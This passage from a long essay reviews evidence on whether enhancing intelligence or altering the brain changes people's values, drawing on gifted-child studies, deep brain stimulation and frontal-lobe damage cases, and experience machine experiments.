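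This would make it hard to pick out the kindest enhanced children early. If an institution chose the tenth of 13-year-olds who scored highest on social values, and the correlation between scores at 13 and 33 was 0.37, about a quarter of those chosen would score below the average for the whole age group at 33.

Early values helped predict what people chose to do. Among 432 participants, SAT scores at 13 accounted for 10% of the differences between those who later took degrees in the humanities, in maths or science, and in other subjects. Values accounted for another 13%. The same combination of scores predicted occupations at 33, and a study summarized by the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center found that it predicted the fields in which people had become eminent by 50.

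The future mathematicians and scientists had tended to score high on theoretical values and low on social and religious ones. If enhanced people chose careers the same way, those who wanted to do technical work on AI safety might care less about other people than the rest. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the questionnaire makes people choose between values. A girl who cares a lot about both truth and her neighbours, but slightly more about truth, gets a lower social score than a girl who cares little about either but slightly prefers her neighbours.

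### Terman's children and the most extreme cases

The Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known earlier study in 1921, following 1,528 gifted Californian children, most with IQs in the top 1%. Some took honesty tests that gave them a chance to cheat or to exaggerate how many books they had read, and the average nine-year-old among them did about as well as an ordinary twelve-year-old. Most of the children became successful and contented adults, although Lovecky, a psychologist who reviewed this research, notes that by age 62 the men had the same dissatisfactions with family life as most people.

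But Terman relied largely on teachers to suggest which children to test, and teachers are more likely to think of a bright, well-behaved child than a bright, disruptive one. The children's good character may partly reflect how he found them. Most were white and middle-class, and Terman helped some with their careers. His test also missed Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Including Shockley would have raised the group's ability but not obviously its kindness, since he later campaigned for paying people with low IQs to be sterilized.

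The only evidence on still higher ability comes from case studies. Leta Hollingworth's *Children Above 180 IQ* (1942) describes twelve children, several of whom worried about death and about good and evil much earlier than most. They were often lonely, because children their age didn't understand their games and older ones didn't want them around. Hollingworth thought an IQ of roughly 125 to 155 was best for making friends and becoming a leader. She remarked that many reformers had been killed by a mob they were trying to improve. She thought one of the hardest lessons for gifted children was that most people don't want the same things from life as they do, and the enhanced Joan who takes away Mr Ellis's television out of kindness has not learned it.

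Miraca Gross followed 60 Australians with IQs of 160 or more from childhood into adulthood. Those who had skipped several years of school generally had good friendships and careers, while many who stayed with children of their own age had trouble making friends. Schools may have been more willing to advance children who already got on well with others, so skipping years may not be the whole explanation. Still, the loneliness seems to come at least partly from a lack of peers with similar ability. A large generation of enhanced children would have such peers, though they might then have less reason to befriend anyone else.

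Gross also found that many of the children she studied reasoned about moral dilemmas like people several years older. She used the Defining Issues Test, which asks people which considerations matter most in a dilemma. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) gave it to gifted adolescents and concluded that their high scores reflected verbal ability. A child may recognize the most sophisticated argument for helping a stranger without being any more likely to help.

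### Separating ability from upbringing

Gifted children tend to have educated parents, comfortable homes and good schools, any of which might affect their values. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) found that among 7,070 Britons, those with higher intelligence at 10 had more socially liberal and anti-racist attitudes at 30. They may have become more liberal because they were clever, or because clever children often have liberal parents.

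Comparing siblings helps rule out family background as an explanation, because they have the same parents and usually the same home. Comparing their genes helps further. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so chance decides which of two sisters gets more of the variants associated with high intelligence. If the sister with more of these variants tends to have different values, the parents' wealth or opinions can't explain the difference.

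In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) compared members of the same family in more than 300 American families. Within families, people with higher polygenic scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. So did people with higher measured IQs, even after adjustment for income and education. Some of the genetic variants might affect political attitudes directly instead of through intelligence, but clinics that selected or edited embryos for them would get both effects, so the distinction hardly matters for predicting the results of enhancement.

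This is some of the best evidence that differences in ability within the natural range change values. Whether the change is an improvement depends partly on one's politics, and may also depend on the time and place. If intelligent people are quicker to adopt the opinions that educated people around them admire, greater ability might have made people more devout in 1650.

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied about 700,000 Swedish men and found that those who did better on an intelligence test at 18 were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The association was only about half as strong among full brothers, so family background seems to explain much of it, but not all. Cleverer men may also be better at avoiding arrest, or have more to lose.

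Intelligence can improve people's behaviour without making them care more about others. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people by intelligence and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. The more intelligent groups learned to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined in the others. But when the game was likely to end sooner, the more intelligent groups cooperated no more than the rest. They had apparently understood that in the longer game, betrayal would leave them worse off later. Enhanced people who expected to need ordinary people's help in future might treat them well for the same reason, and stop when they no longer needed it.

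### Why so few very clever people work on AI risk

In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai takes the lack of work on AI risk by people with IQs above 145 as a sign that intelligence brings little strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly. He estimates that there are about 11 million such people and gives the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Dai says that ten years ago one could assume they had never thought about AI, but that this explanation no longer works.

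The figure of 11 million is uncertain because Dai assumed a worldwide average IQ of 100. Another commenter objected that this average comes from rich, healthy countries. If the worldwide average were 90, only about a million people would score above 145. Dai's point still holds, since even a million is far more than the number of people working on AI risk.

His conclusion doesn't follow as easily. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI risk and half of them have IQs above 145. Then only one in 11,000 of the people in Dai's estimate does this work, but among everyone else the rate is about one in eight million. High intelligence would make someone roughly 750 times more likely to work on the problem, even though almost nobody of either kind does. (The figure of 2,000 is invented, but any small number divided in this way would give the same ratio.)

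The low rate is still a problem for the plan. If enhanced people took up the work as rarely as Dai's 11 million, ten thousand of them would include about one researcher. Advocates have to hope that people with much greater ability would see the danger more clearly, or that parents and teachers would interest them in it.

The low rate is also weak evidence about values, because people who care as much as Dai does may disagree with him about the danger. To learn whether clever people care less, we would have to find some who agreed with him and thought they could help, and see what they did.

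### Beyond the edge of the data

On a normal curve, one person in 10,000 scores at least 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 156. People above that threshold have an average IQ of about 159. SMPY's third group probably has somewhat lower general ability than this, because a child could qualify with a single outstanding score. The men in the 2017–18 survey had averaged 715 in maths as children but only 529 on the verbal test. Benson-Tilsen's target is seven standard deviations above the mean, so the largest body of evidence on extreme ability reaches little more than half that level.

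| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | How rare | Expected number among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

Researchers would struggle to find enough people with IQs above 175 for a study, let alone identify them reliably. Hollingworth's cases don't solve this problem, because her IQs were ratios of mental age to actual age. A six-year-old who performed like an average eleven-year-old scored 183. On the modern scale, an IQ of 180 should occur about once in 20 million people, so she would have been lucky to find one such child around New York, rather than a dozen. Claims that some people have IQs above 200 generally rest on similar ratios.

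Even if the data showed no trend within the range, values could still differ a lot outside it. Suppose the SMPY surveys had included a good measure of concern for strangers, and the 334 respondents from the third group had scored the same on average as the 1,159 from the first. With samples of this size, the true difference could still be about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, across a gap in average ability of about 1.3 standard deviations.

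If concern fell in a straight line with ability, a true difference of 0.12 would become about 0.4 by seven standard deviations. If the decline grew with the square of the distance from the first group, it would reach about 1.4, and the average person at that level would care less about strangers than nine-tenths of the first group did. The surveys could not distinguish either decline, or a rise of the same size, from no change. If concern stayed level up to an IQ of 175 and then collapsed, surveys of people below 175 would show no sign of the collapse, however many people took part.

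The link between height and health is a real example of a trend that breaks down. A man of 190 centimetres is usually about as healthy as a man of 175. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 272 centimetres, needed leg braces to walk, and died at 22 from an infection that a brace had caused. He grew so tall because of an overactive pituitary gland, which is not why most tall men are tall.

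Embryo selection would at least use the same common variants that make some people cleverer than their siblings. This is a reason to trust the existing evidence a little beyond the IQ range it covers, perhaps for a child with an IQ of 165 or 170. It is a weaker reason at 205, because no one has ever had that many of these variants together. A variant that slightly weakens sympathy might do no noticeable harm in someone who has few others like it, but might do harm in someone who has many. Natural selection can't have removed harmful combinations that have never occurred.

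## What happens to values when the brain is altered

Enhancing an adult would mean changing brain tissue directly, which doesn't happen to lottery winners or people born gifted. The evidence about such changes comes from medicine. Neurosurgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of well over 100,000 people, and tumours, accidents and operations have destroyed tissue in many more. Most of these patients were adults whose families already knew them well and can say whether they now care about different things.

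### Deep brain stimulation and the off switch

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes far below the cortex and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. For Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slowness, the target is usually the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), it may be the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum that responds to rewards. Clinicians can then adjust the strength of the current, the length of each pulse and the number of pulses per second.

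Deep brain stimulation, which treats tremor with electric current, could plausibly affect character too. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that the brain's circuit for movement runs alongside others for emotion and self-restraint, and that the current may spread to them.

Doctors can also switch the stimulator off. If a patient loses a new interest whenever the current stops and regains it when the current returns, the current is probably helping to cause the interest. Nobody can run this test on a surgical lesion, and it is slower with many drugs because they take days or weeks to leave the body.

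Comparing a patient's values with the stimulator on and off is only a partial test. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, note that some effects take hours to fade, that the electrodes leave scars, and that the patient still remembers what happened while the device was on. Some effects last longer. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man who became preoccupied with gambling after doctors activated two more contacts on an electrode. He came to believe the doctors were conspiring against him with the police, and he threatened to kill his wife. When they turned the stimulator off, his Parkinson's symptoms returned at once, but the mania continued.

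Switching off the current also brings back the illness. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) explains why this matters by describing three possible results.

| With the stimulator on | With it off | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The illness doesn't improve, but personality changes | The change disappears | Stimulation causes the change directly |
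| The illness improves, and personality stays the same | Personality stays the same | Relief from illness doesn't have to change personality |
| The illness improves, and personality changes | The change disappears | Either stimulation or relief could be the cause |

The last row often describes patients whose personality changes. To find the cause, researchers would need a comparison group that had improved just as much without stimulation. Pugh and colleagues doubt that anyone could recruit one, because people usually get electrodes only after other treatments have failed. Patients who receive the drug levodopa through a pump are close to such a group. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 2025) studied 15 of them alongside 17 patients with stimulators, but had to rely on patients' and relatives' memories of what the patients used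 to be like.

Pugh and colleagues think a change in a patient's personality can matter morally whatever caused it, so the cause is not the most important question. The cause matters more for enhancement, because we can learn little about healthy people from changes caused by relief from illness, whereas the current's direct effects might also occur in them.

### What trials and reviews have found

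The EARLYSTIM trial randomly assigned 251 people with Parkinson's disease to deep brain stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen*, a Dutch news report, says that stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of the medication. These can include gambling and compulsive shopping, so the stimulated patients may have behaved more like their old selves. But all the patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the trial wasn't designed to measure values.

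Boel and colleagues (2016) measured personality in a randomised trial, but all 128 patients received stimulation because the trial compared two targets in the brain. It therefore can't show how the patients' personalities would have changed without stimulation. Wilt and colleagues, summarising the trial, list no change in conscientiousness or neuroticism, and mixed evidence of a decline in extraversion, openness and agreeableness. Of these traits, agreeableness, which includes sympathy and cooperation, is the closest to concern for other people.

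*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, a study by Pham and colleagues, tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients reported less persistence and less self-transcendence, a trait that includes spirituality and feeling part of something larger. Their relatives, but not the patients, reported that the patients acted with less forethought. The study used about 17 scales, so chance alone would produce roughly one such result. None of the three results remained statistically significant after the usual correction for so many tests.

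A study of this size could also miss a rare disaster. If stimulation drastically changed one patient in 50, a group of 40 would include no such patient about 45% of the time.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and got worse in another 35%. A later study by the same team found no change in personality. Wilt and colleagues reviewed the whole literature and found very little evidence that stimulation changes broad personality traits in people with Parkinson's disease.

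But values differ from traits. A conscientious person can work hard for a charity or for a fraudster. Wilt and colleagues put goals and values in a separate layer of personality, which researchers have studied much less than traits. In the few studies that let patients choose what to measure, patients made progress towards their goals in work, leisure and relationships. The importance they gave to those goals sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

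In 2018, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that philosophers' claims about brain stimulation and the self went beyond the data. Pugh and colleagues report that only eight primary studies, or 12.5% of those reviewed, offered significant evidence of changes to personality, identity or the self, and none of the eight had a control group. They agree that these changes seem to be relatively rare, but say that case studies and knowledge of brain mechanisms still count as evidence. Another reply, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, stresses that Parkinson's disease itself damages regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgement. A patient might therefore have changed just as much without surgery.

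There is even less evidence about values in psychiatric patients, because the main trials measured symptoms. In the largest controlled trial for depression, Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 people and left the current off in some of them for six months. About a fifth of each group improved substantially, so a patient who feels like a new person after surgery may be responding to hope or attention. But stimulation can change feelings in the short term. In *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects*, Neuroskeptic describes a 36-year-old woman with severe depression who had many different emotional experiences when researchers stimulated ten sites in her brain.

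### A new favourite singer

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a Dutchman who had suffered from OCD for 46 years. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones. In December 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes targeting his nucleus accumbens. Within six months his OCD had gone from extremely severe to mild, and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II". Around then he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. When the stimulator ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

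Stimulation almost certainly played a part, since Mr B.'s taste changed with the current. But he is in the last row of Pugh and colleagues' table. He liked to imagine himself as the hero of a film while he listened, and Mantione and colleagues suggest that the songs may have suited his new confidence. If his anxiety returned when the battery failed, his confidence may have gone too. Chance also mattered, because the device was not set to make him like Johnny Cash in particular. The current may have made certain sounds more rewarding, and he then happened to hear Cash on the radio.

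The case is unsettling, even though a change in musical taste is fairly harmless, because Mr B. experienced his new love of the music as his own and could give reasons for it, such as the singer's deep voice. An enhanced person whose concern for others had changed in the same way might also give sincere and plausible reasons, and never suspect that the implant had caused the change.

### The patient who chose to be manic

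*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic after three years of deep brain stimulation, with chaotic behaviour, delusions of grandeur and serious debts. When doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. No setting relieved the mania and left him able to move, so he could either live in a nursing home, bedridden but with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but mobile.

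The doctors asked the patient to decide while the stimulation was off and he was competent to make the choice. He chose to have it turned back on, and they committed him to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

This shows that we can learn little about a person's values from what he consents to. He accepted megalomania so that he could move, not because he had decided it was a better outlook on life. Someone might similarly take a well-paid job that he expects to make him callous. People might accept an enhancement for similar reasons. If Joan agreed to an operation that would double her memory and dull her sympathy, we couldn't infer that she approved of caring less.

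### Shame, generosity and cruelty

If Byrnes is right that innate drives sit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, stimulating those regions should affect how people feel about things, and in a few cases it has done so dramatically. *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with electrodes in 170 brain regions. Current near one part of the hypothalamus caused profound shame, sadness and fear. Similar stimulation makes animals attack, but this patient felt no anger. The researchers also pretended to stimulate the patient and varied the strength of the current, so expectation is unlikely to explain the patient's reactions.

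In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease who had no history of depression. Within seconds of electrical stimulation in her midbrain, she wept and said that she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted less than two minutes after the current stopped. Because the wish passed so quickly, it was a passing want, even though she sounded as if her values had collapsed. If the current had been permanent, it might have counted as a change in her values.

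Chen and Macosko also list extreme generosity among the effects of stimulating these regions, but the cases they cite involved drugs. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* (Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues, 2021) describes three men who had been taking dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine. One supported three asylum seekers with more than 15,000 Swiss francs. He felt deep compassion for them and didn't want to stop, even though he was borrowing from his parents. Another, a taxi driver, lent thousands of francs to his customers. He also felt compassion, but said he hadn't wanted to lend the money and couldn't refuse. The third gave about 2.9 million francs to a massage therapist who kept asking for more, and hid it from his wife. All three became less generous after their doctors reduced or stopped the drug, though this took about five months for the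 third man.

Only the first man seems to have acquired anything like a new value. The taxi driver was acting against his own wishes, and the third man kept giving partly because he hoped to get his money back. Someone who saw only their bank statements would have seen the same change in all three men.

The drugs don't always make people kinder. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* mentions a man who maimed and killed dozens of cats after he started taking ropinirole, the drug that preceded two of the three cases of generosity. He stopped harming cats after he came off the drug. Ropinirole may weaken restraint or intensify whatever a person already finds rewarding, since it evidently doesn't produce one particular motive.

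Amstutz and colleagues also review experiments on healthy people, where illness could not complicate the results. In one, women who took a single dose of pramipexole, another dopamine agonist, shared less money with people close to them and more with distant acquaintances and strangers than women who took a placebo did. Someone who believes in impartial charity might call this an improvement, though someone who puts family first might disagree. The experiment is limited evidence that a chemical can shift the balance between loyalty and wider concern without making a person ill.

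### Medication, recovery and families

Doctors usually reduce a Parkinson's patient's drugs after successful brain-stimulation surgery. In one group of 24 patients, stimulation reduced disability by about 69% and allowed doctors to cut the levodopa dose by 60%, according to Relias Media's *Behavioral Disorders, Parkinson’s Disease, and Subthalamic Stimulation*. If a man then stops gambling, the lower dose may be the reason. Wilt and colleagues note that cutting these drugs can also cause apathy, so a woman who loses interest in her grandchildren after surgery may need more medication rather than weaker stimulation.

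Recovery also gives people new options. Suppose a man's wife has dressed and fed him for ten years. After surgery he can manage alone, and he starts spending his evenings at a chess club. His wife may think he has become selfish, but his values may not have changed. He may have wanted to play chess all along and only now have the chance.

Families compare a patient with different earlier versions of him. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises interviews in which some participants felt stimulation had restored the person they knew before the illness. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described new impulsiveness, selfishness or irritability. Some of these changes faded within months, others lasted, and some exaggerated traits that had developed during the illness.

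Some patients with OCD may have no healthy adult self to compare with the person they are after treatment. Mr B., for example, had been ill since he was about 13. *Becoming more oneself?*, which draws on interviews with 18 OCD patients, discusses how this makes a change in personality hard to define. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that such a change may be part of recovery, because the treatment aims to remove thoughts and behaviours that the patient doesn't want. A woman who no longer washes her hands for four hours a day hasn't lost a value, because she never endorsed the washing.

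### Damage to the frontal lobes

The clearest effects on moral life come from damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps connect decisions with feelings. In 1985 Eslinger and Damasio described a successful accountant, known as EVR, who lost much of this region when surgeons removed a tumour. He still did extremely well on intelligence tests and could reason well about hypothetical moral dilemmas. His principles seemed intact, but they no longer guided his life. He went bankrupt, divorced twice and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

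*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients who had this damage with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. In one dilemma, soldiers will find and kill a group of hidden villagers unless someone smothers a crying baby. The six patients were much more willing than the others to approve of acts like smothering the baby. But they agreed with the others about easier cases, such as a teenager who wants to kill her unwanted newborn.

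A missing emotion can make people look coldly rational in one test and spiteful or forgiving in another, so the damage had not simply made these patients impartial. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that patients with similar injuries were more likely than other people to turn down unfair offers of money, even though refusing left them with nothing. Young and colleagues (2010) found that such patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm someone.

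Early damage seems to be worse. Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old, one in a road accident and one through a tumour. They had grown up in stable homes with siblings who did well, and their basic intellectual abilities were normal. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Two cases can't establish a rule, but Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later found that people injured in childhood were more willing to approve of harming others for selfish reasons. An adult may be able to rely on moral knowledge she acquired before her injury, while an injured child may never acquire it.

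Surgeons sometimes treat OCD with a capsulotomy, an operation that cuts connections between the frontal lobes and deeper regions. Rück and colleagues (2008) followed 25 people who had the operation. Their OCD symptoms fell by about half on average, but ten had significant problems with apathy, disinhibition or planning. Six of those ten had received high doses of radiation or more than one operation, so the amount of damage probably matters.

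Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 family members of people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or a disease of the motor nerves. Relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become a different person when the patient's moral character had changed. Memory loss had no measurable effect on this feeling once Strohminger and Nichols took other changes into account. Relatives reported the greatest disruption to identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often destroys empathy early.

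This makes relatives useful but not neutral witnesses. Tobia (2015) asked people about a man whose brain injury had made him either crueller or kinder. They were more likely to say he was no longer the same person if he had become crueller. Families might therefore be slower to notice a change they liked. If an enhancement made Joan always obliging, her brother might not ask whether anything was wrong.

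### Asking the patient twice

We usually can't ask both the earlier and the later person about a change in values, but a stimulator nearly lets us. With the device off, a patient can remember what he cared about when it was on, and he knows what caused the change. This almost meets the working standard from the discussion of slavery, in which the earlier person judges a change after learning what the later person knows.

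Meier and D'Sa propose using the off switch in this way for medical decisions. In their fictional example, Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she rejects a long operation that might remove the cancer, but when it is off, she feels able to face the operation. She is legally competent to decide in both states. Her values may also be the same in both, since she could want to live just as much in each and differ only in how well she expects to cope. A different choice therefore doesn't by itself show that a value has changed.

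Doctors could record Ruth's reasons in one state and read them to her in the other. They would then have to switch the device again so that she could respond in both states. If she still disagreed with herself, Meier and D'Sa say, she would have no neutral position from which to settle the matter, because the device is always either on or off. Doctors could follow the decision she makes in her usual state, or her latest decision, but neither rule shows which decision is more truly hers. They could also look for a treatment that she accepts in both states, if there is one.

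Suppose a removable implant improves Joan's concentration, and she stops giving to the food bank. If she approves of stopping only while the implant is on, that is a reason to be suspicious of her approval. If she disapproves whether it is on or off, she is like the taxi driver who couldn't refuse his customers. If she approves either way, perhaps because she has found a better charity, the implant may have helped her discover something she can still recognise without it.

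Even that wouldn't prove her right, since a cruel man might approve of his cruelty both with the device on and with it off. The test can also be unfair to the patient with the device off, who may be in pain or unable to move when the doctors ask. It works best for someone healthy in both states, and no patient in these studies was.

### Which alterations reach values

Values seem to survive much interference with the brain. Most people who receive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease show no clear change in character, and families usually still see a patient who has lost much of his memory as the same person. Changes to the systems that make things feel rewarding, painful or shameful, and to the frontal regions that bring those feelings into decisions, seem to pose the greatest danger to values. Adults with frontal damage often keep their moral principles but stop living by them, whereas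 dopamine drugs can give someone a new passion or take away his restraint.

An enhancement might not affect these systems, and a surgeon who knew about them could try to avoid them. But all this evidence comes from treatments and injuries, and hardly any of it involves a gain in thinking ability. EVR kept a very high IQ after his operation, which shows that intelligence can't replace whatever he lost. Nobody has yet tested surgery that leaves the emotional systems alone and makes the rest of the brain far more capable.

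Edited embryos resemble the children with early damage more than they resemble Mr B. If an edit weakened the feelings through which children learn to care about others, the effect could not be switched off.

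## How people judge options no one has had before

Even if an enhancement left Joan's feelings intact, it would give her choices that nobody has faced. Researchers can't offer people such choices, but they can describe one and ask people what they would do. They have done this repeatedly with an imaginary machine that gives its user any experience she wants.

### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in 1974. Inside it, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In his 1989 version, you have to decide whether to enter for the rest of your life. Friendly aliens offer the machines to everyone, so you needn't stay outside to help other people.

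Nozick expected most people to refuse, and thought this would show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Philosophers have used the example mainly against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. People can want things that aren't good for them, so a majority preference for reality doesn't by itself prove hedonism false. But if most people would turn down a lifetime of bliss to stay in the real world, perhaps the best explanation is that contact with reality is good in itself.

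People might also refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they prefer whatever life they already have, real or not, because they don't trust the machine to work, or because they are picturing something different from what he described. For decades most philosophers considered his argument decisive, and hardly anyone tested it.

### Learning that you are already inside

In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed checking this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. De Brigard tried this on undergraduates in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). They imagined a visitor telling them that, because of a mix-up, their whole lives had been a simulation, and offering to unplug them. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them, compared with 13% of those told they were really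 prisoners in a maximum-security jail and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

The Monaco result is the surprising one, since that life would have been both real and luxurious. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have known, whether real or virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions risk aversion.

Only 24 students answered each version, so the true figure for Monaco could be between about 30% and 70%. When De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed in the machine. Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% stayed, so the pattern isn't limited to students. But Smith also noted that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, so a man who turns down Monaco because his wife wouldn't be there isn't obviously biased.

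### A stranger, a pill and two equal lives

Dan Weijers tried to remove the distractions one at a time. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), he gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) refused the machine. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people. Weijers thought another tenth had overactive imaginations, for example because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this partly unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

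Other students read altered versions, whose effects Weijers later summarized in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). A clearer story with fewer distractions raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what the students would do themselves, added 12 points. Weijers then changed the story so that Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and neither was the status quo. This added another 12 points, and 55% of the 82 students who read this version said that Boris should choose the machine.

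On these figures, familiarity alone explains less than a third of the 40-point change. Choosing for a stranger may reduce status quo bias too, but it could also make people more casual about what that person would lose. Reality was also a poor option for Boris, because nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine.

Weijers also used paid online participants to test how much relationships matter. When he offered 140 of them a machine for themselves, 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all entered separate machines and would never be in contact again, and 68% of them thought they should accept. People seem to value reality in large part because of the particular people in it.

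When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. This may be because people distrust electrodes and tanks more than pills. But the pill also left people in the real world and changed only how they felt about it, so the experiment can't separate distrust of the technology from the wish for contact with reality.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that people who chose the machine for Boris might value reality, but less than pleasure. Rowland rewrote the story so that life in the machine and life in reality would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

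The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had partly answered this by asking people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. The encyclopedia's stronger objection is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who thought reality was probably worthless had a reason to choose it, in case they were wrong. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

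### Whether one set of values could explain the answers

A person with stable values could give most of these answers, even though they look erratic. Suppose Joan gives 5 points to contact with reality, 6 to the machine's extra pleasure, and 2 to whichever life she already has. If she lives in reality, she would stay there, by 7 points to 6. When she chooses for Boris, who is equally used to both lives, the 2 points don't apply, so she would pick the machine, by 6 points to 5.

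| Version | Points for reality | Points for the machine | Joan's choice | People who chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer | 5 + 2 | 6 | Reality | 16% |
| Already inside, really a prisoner | 5 | 20 + 2 | Machine | 87% |
| Boris, machine more pleasant | 5 | 6 | Machine | 55% |
| Boris, lives equally pleasant | 5 | 0 | Reality | 10% |
| Already inside, really a rich artist | 5 + 3 | 2 | Reality | 50% |

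(The machine gets 20 points for pleasure in the second row because prison is so unpleasant, and reality gets 3 in the last because Monaco is so agreeable.)

Joan agrees with the majority in the first four rows, and her values are the same throughout. The artist case is harder to explain, because she would stay in the machine only if she gave her familiar life more than 8 points. Half of De Brigard's students did stay, so either some people are very attached to what they know, or they were thinking about the family and friends they would lose.

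These experiments are fairly consistent with the optimistic reading, that people have stable values obscured by a bias, but they don't show what those values are. Someone who gave reality 1 point, the machine's extra pleasure 2 and familiarity 2 would make the same five choices as Joan. But if Boris's machine became a quarter less pleasant, Joan would choose reality for him, while the other person would still choose the machine.

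It's also unclear whether Joan's 2 points for familiarity are a mistake. In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (2014), Caviola, Mannino and colleagues say that a preference for the status quo is not irrational in someone who still holds it after reflection. They think most people would reject it, and suggest testing this by telling people about the bias and seeing whether they change their minds. Weijers gave each student only one version, so none had to reconcile two answers. Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions, and they were only slightly more consistent than other people.

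Weijers explains why intuitions about unfamiliar options might be unreliable in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013). When people encounter something new, their brains quickly and unconsciously compare it with past experiences and produce a good or bad feeling. Nobody has lived in an experience machine, so the closest matches may be hospitals, drug addiction or computers that crash. The feeling then reflects those associations, even if the thought experiment rules them out, and people can't tell by introspection where it came from.

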